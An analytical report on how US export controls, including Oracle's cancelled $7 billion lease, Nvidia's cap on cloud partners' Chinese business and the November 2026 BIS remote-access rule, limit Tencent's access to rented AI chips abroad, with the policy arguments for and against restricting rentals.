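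A large customer that commits for five years can expect a discount. The advance payment of $2.1 billion, 30% of the $7 billion total, also reduced Oracle's need to borrow. Oracle was partly financing its data centers with debt, at rates of up to 8.65% in a recent funding round, and borrowing $2.1 billion at that rate would cost about $180 million a year. The low price could also mean that some of the chips were older models. Neither company has said which chips the lease covered.

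If the chips were H100s, their combined TPP would have been about 1.6 billion, twice the basic three-year cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a country in its middle group. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. That would require the chips to work together on one model, which is difficult when they are spread over several data centers.

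Tencent wanted computing power mainly for its own models. Its executives said new capacity would go first to training larger versions of Hunyuan, the company's family of AI models, and then to running them. Tencent Cloud might later rent some of it to customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent's cash flow was negative by 13.8 billion yuan (about $2.06 billion), the first negative figure in more than a decade. The chief financial officer, John Lo, attributed it to spending on AI infrastructure and advance payments for computing. The shortfall was close to 30% of the Oracle deal, though this may be a coincidence.

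On November 4, about a month after the lease became public, the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle had cancelled it after US officials raised concerns with the company. This report, too, relied on unnamed sources (Stan, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify it, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not answer Reuters' requests for comment (TechNode, *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure*, 2026). It is unclear whether Tencent had started using the chips or had paid the advance.

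The *Financial Times* had reported in October that US export rules allowed such leases. If its account of the cancellation is right, US officials stopped the deal by pressuring Oracle, about two weeks before a new BIS rule required licenses for large rentals by Chinese companies.

Tencent was also under pressure at home. Senior officials from Guangdong province, where it has its headquarters, reportedly visited the company and urged it to support Chinese chips. Stan presents the visit as pressure from Beijing, although the officials were provincial. Their request would fit national policy, since China had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers about a year earlier. Tencent has an interest in domestic chips because it backs the Chinese chipmaker Enflame, whose shares nearly tripled on their first day of trading in Shanghai in September. But it has also placed large orders for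 the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy. It is unclear from the reports how much the visit contributed to the end of the Oracle deal.

### Nvidia's 51% condition

The day before the report of Oracle's cancellation, the *Financial Times*, citing five unnamed people, reported that Nvidia had begun to limit how much business its cloud partners could do with Chinese customers. Partners would have to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed on the condition verbally and that it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said US policy encouraged cloud providers to build on American technology.

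Accounts of the condition differ on what the percentage measures. Stan refers to services in one article and capacity in another, while *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a threshold for revenue from outside China. The measure used could determine whether a provider complies. If a company rented 6,000 chips to Chinese customers at $1.60 an hour and 4,000 to others at $2.80, Chinese customers would use 60% of its capacity but supply only 46% of its revenue, so it would pass a revenue test and fail a capacity test. A test based on where revenue comes from might also not count a payment from Tencent's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese, while a test based on the customer's ownership would.

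The condition would be hardest on small providers that depend on one Chinese customer. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accounted for nearly 75% of the British cloud company Nscale's 2025 sales, according to Nscale's filings. A provider so dependent on one customer would have to find many others before it could sign a new contract with Nvidia. Datasection could face the same problem if most of its revenue comes from Tencent, although its American customer in Thailand would help.

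Spread over five years, the Tencent lease was worth $1.4 billion a year. If the test was revenue, a cloud company with no other Chinese customers and more than about $2.9 billion in annual sales could have taken on the lease and stayed under 49%. Nvidia's condition would probably not have prevented a deal like Oracle's. The condition also had no legal force of its own, and Nvidia could enforce it only through its contracts and its choice of whom to supply.

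## The November 2026 rule on remote access and its effect on Tencent

On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, so rentals the size of Tencent's reported deals with Datasection and Oracle would now need US approval. The rule doesn't cover smaller rentals, but some chip sellers reportedly won't supply anyone who rents to Chinese companies.

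### What led to the rule

Congress had been working on limits to remote access for more than a year. In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend US export controls to the use of chips over a network. Lawler argued that China was using the cloud to sidestep controls on physical exports, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December.

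In August, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that US restrictions could expand from chip shipments to remote use of chips. By November 12, the Commerce Department was finalizing a rule on remote access, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

A scandal at Nvidia probably sped up the rule. Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder, resigned as chief executive the week before BIS released it, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Huang was back in the job by early December, according to *No Red Flags*, an analysis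 from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Commerce also skipped the public comment period that usually comes before a rule takes effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still change the details.

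### The threshold for rentals

The rental control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to anyone who exports or reexports the chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies that the headquarters rule covers, including Tencent. The control also covers the weaker chips in category 3A090.b. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, following an executive order.)

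A "significant" volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

These chips usually come eight to a server, so a provider would reach the threshold with about 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers. If Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips were all B200s, their combined TPP would be 540 million, or 45 times the threshold. Tencent would have exceeded the threshold by renting just over 2% of those chips at one site.

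The threshold is low compared with what large training runs need. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. They could still adapt an existing model to a new task or serve a mid-sized model to many users.

A provider can't avoid the control simply by dividing the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company rented Tencent 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka. Each site would be well below the limit, but if the two were linked, the rule would count them together, for a total of 12.6 million TPP. Cloud providers often link their availability zones so that one can take over from another.

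Tencent could try to rent from unconnected companies instead. Ten providers with 700 H100s each would give it 7,000 chips without any one of them crossing the threshold. This arrangement could work for inference, since separate groups of chips can answer different users. It would be much less useful for training one large model, because the chips would need to exchange data constantly. Connecting the sites to allow this might also make them "linked". Using an intermediary wouldn't help, because the rule counts indirect access.

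The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely reversing it. The license requirement still applies to the chips. If a data center abroad that already has them later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a license.

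This design leaves out data centers in the United States, because delivering a chip there is not an export. As Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. Tencent already has cloud regions in Virginia and Silicon Valley, but being on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies could make it politically difficult for Tencent to build a large AI site there.

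### Licenses, deadlines and an exemption

BIS will review license applications for rentals case by case, with no announced presumption of approval or denial. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, or until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". If Datasection is still renting Tencent thousands of chips, it needs a license by that February date.

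The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter to Tencent, which needs computing power to choose videos and advertisements for WeChat users. A provider would have to make sure that Tencent was using the chips for that purpose and not to train Hunyuan. The distinction may become harder to draw as companies build recommendation systems around large language models.

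### The new destination rule

The November rule also requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the companies involved file monthly reports. Oracle could therefore install chips in Malaysia without a license under this destination rule, but it would still need one to rent Tencent more than 12,000,000 TPP.

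Tencent has announced or opened cloud regions in all five countries. The change has little effect on its own chip purchases there, which already required a license under the headquarters rule. But a local company that wants to buy chips and rent some to Tencent now needs a license, even if the number it rents to Tencent is below the rental threshold. The US government has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

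BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document. This removed the worldwide license requirement and the export category for the weights of advanced models, but BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The table shows when US rules required a license at four of Tencent's locations. The last four rows apply to a local company that buys chips for its own use and has no Chinese parent.

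| Transaction | Location | End of 2024 | After May 2025 | After November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent buys advanced AI chips | All four | Yes | Yes, though some exporters doubted it until May 2026 | Yes |
| A supplier rents Tencent large amounts of computing | All four | No | No, unless someone involved knows of a military-intelligence or weapons purpose | Yes, above 12,000,000 TPP |
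| A local company buys chips | Riyadh | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| A local company buys chips | Jakarta | No | No | Yes, unless it has a US parent |
| A local company buys chips | Osaka | No | No | No |
| A local company buys chips | Frankfurt | No | No | No |

The "unclear" entry for Riyadh and the earlier doubt about the headquarters rule have the same cause. The AI Diffusion Rule had merged the 2023 license requirement for countries such as Saudi Arabia into the worldwide requirement that BIS then stopped enforcing. BIS said in May 2026 that it had suspended only what the Diffusion Rule added, which suggests that the Saudi requirement survived. But *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) interprets the suspension as covering destination rules for any transaction that doesn't involve a Chinese-headquartered company. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as restoring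 the older requirements, which also implies that they had lapsed in some sense.

### Tencent's response

Tencent's executives discussed the rule on an earnings call on November 18. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said he saw no impact on the cloud business because it mainly runs inference, which needs a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Martin Lau, the president, said training the next version of Hunyuan would take longer. Lau added that the rule "sets everyone back in China". *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Lau said companies would have less advanced computing no matter when they had started leasing or building abroad.

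The difference between Mitchell's answer and Lau's fits Tencent's plan to use new capacity first for training. Mitchell's reassurance may apply less well to cloud customers outside China, because Huawei is Tencent's largest domestic chip supplier and, after BIS's 2025 warning about the Ascend 910 series, installing those chips in Frankfurt or Osaka would be riskier than using them in Shenzhen. Tencent could serve foreign users from China, with longer delays, or from rented capacity below the threshold.

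Tencent is considering moving up to half its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware, including rentals, to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Tencent had not decided how much to move because it was waiting to see how strictly the US would enforce the rule. If it lost all access to Nvidia chips, most of the money would go to Chinese suppliers.

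Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier. Half of 30 billion yuan is less than a fifth of that, so Tencent can afford the switch, but Chinese suppliers may not have enough chips to sell. Reuters' sources said domestic production could not keep up with demand. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had difficulty expanding output. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, the chip designer it backs, but Enflame will have to compete with other designers for manufacturing capacity.

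The November rule makes this shortage worse. BIS already required chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data center chips unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this for chips designed by Chinese companies. TSMC has since suspended some advanced orders from Chinese companies and is generally steering them toward much older manufacturing processes, according to Reuters. The US has now restricted both the Nvidia chips Tencent was renting and some of the Chinese chips that might replace them.

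Suppliers have gone further than the law requires. CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that some sellers of Nvidia chips have told cloud companies they won't supply them if any of the capacity will go to Chinese customers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, notes that this is stricter than Nvidia's own limit of about half the capacity. The sellers' ban would also rule out the small rentals that BIS did not restrict. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If these restrictions last, Tencent may have trouble renting even a few hundred new chips there.

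### The argument over restricting rentals

BIS calls the rental control "a logical extension of existing controls" and cites much the same security risks as it did for the Diffusion Rule. Chan cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If the purpose of the controls is to limit Chinese AI training, a share that large makes the old distinction between buying and renting hard to defend.

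But enforcement may be difficult. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more in servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category includes ordinary servers, but the researchers argue that average unit prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for goods from Indonesia and Malaysia point to AI servers. A control on rentals does not stop smuggling and may encourage it by closing a legal route.

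The rule's supporters can reply that a large rental is easier to find than a smuggled server. Thousands of chips working together need a building, a power supply and a paying customer, and the operator usually wants to buy more Nvidia chips later. The new destination rule also lets BIS examine sales to Malaysia before the chips arrive. The reaction of Nvidia's sellers suggests that the threat of losing future supplies works, at least for now. It will work less well against an operator that doesn't know who its customer's real customer is.

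American companies and their partners also lose business under the control. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), though some of that business may belong to non-American companies. Sellers have put thousands of Nvidia B300 chips on the market, many originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. But rental prices for B300s have fallen only about 7% in a month, according to Stan, and Asian data centers are looking for American customers. If those customers take the capacity, much of the loss will be temporary for the industry as a whole. An operator that borrowed to build for one Chinese tenant could still be in serious trouble.

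Some critics expect the rule to strengthen Chinese chipmakers. Lau said that US controls would speed up the development of China's chip industry and that all Chinese AI companies would eventually have to rely on it. Tencent would benefit from that outcome through Enflame, but its spending plans are also consistent with Lau's prediction. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the company's own chips could already support training very large models, but he expected production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028.

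China was promoting domestic chips well before November, so the rule's defenders can argue that it would have built up its chip industry anyway. The shortage is slowing Chinese AI companies. Reuters reported that Z.AI, a startup, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot AI, a competitor, had warned that major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. The evidence for a delay in the next year or two is stronger than the evidence about who will benefit in the long run. Whether the delay is worth the extra revenue for Huawei and Enflame depends largely on how important AI progress is in that period.

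China's government has called the rule "economic coercion" and threatened countermeasures.

Lawyers have also questioned how BIS treats deals made before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects for Chinese companies "significant but contestable". If some of those projects were already illegal, their owners could face penalties for past conduct even if they obtain licenses by February. Wiley's account of the earlier rules on cloud services supports the owners' position.

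BIS's argument is reasonable where someone equipped a data center for a single Chinese tenant, since the headquarters rule arguably covered those chips already. It is much weaker for a provider that bought chips for general use and later rented some to Tencent. BIS calls the rental requirement a "new control", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that such rentals already needed a license.
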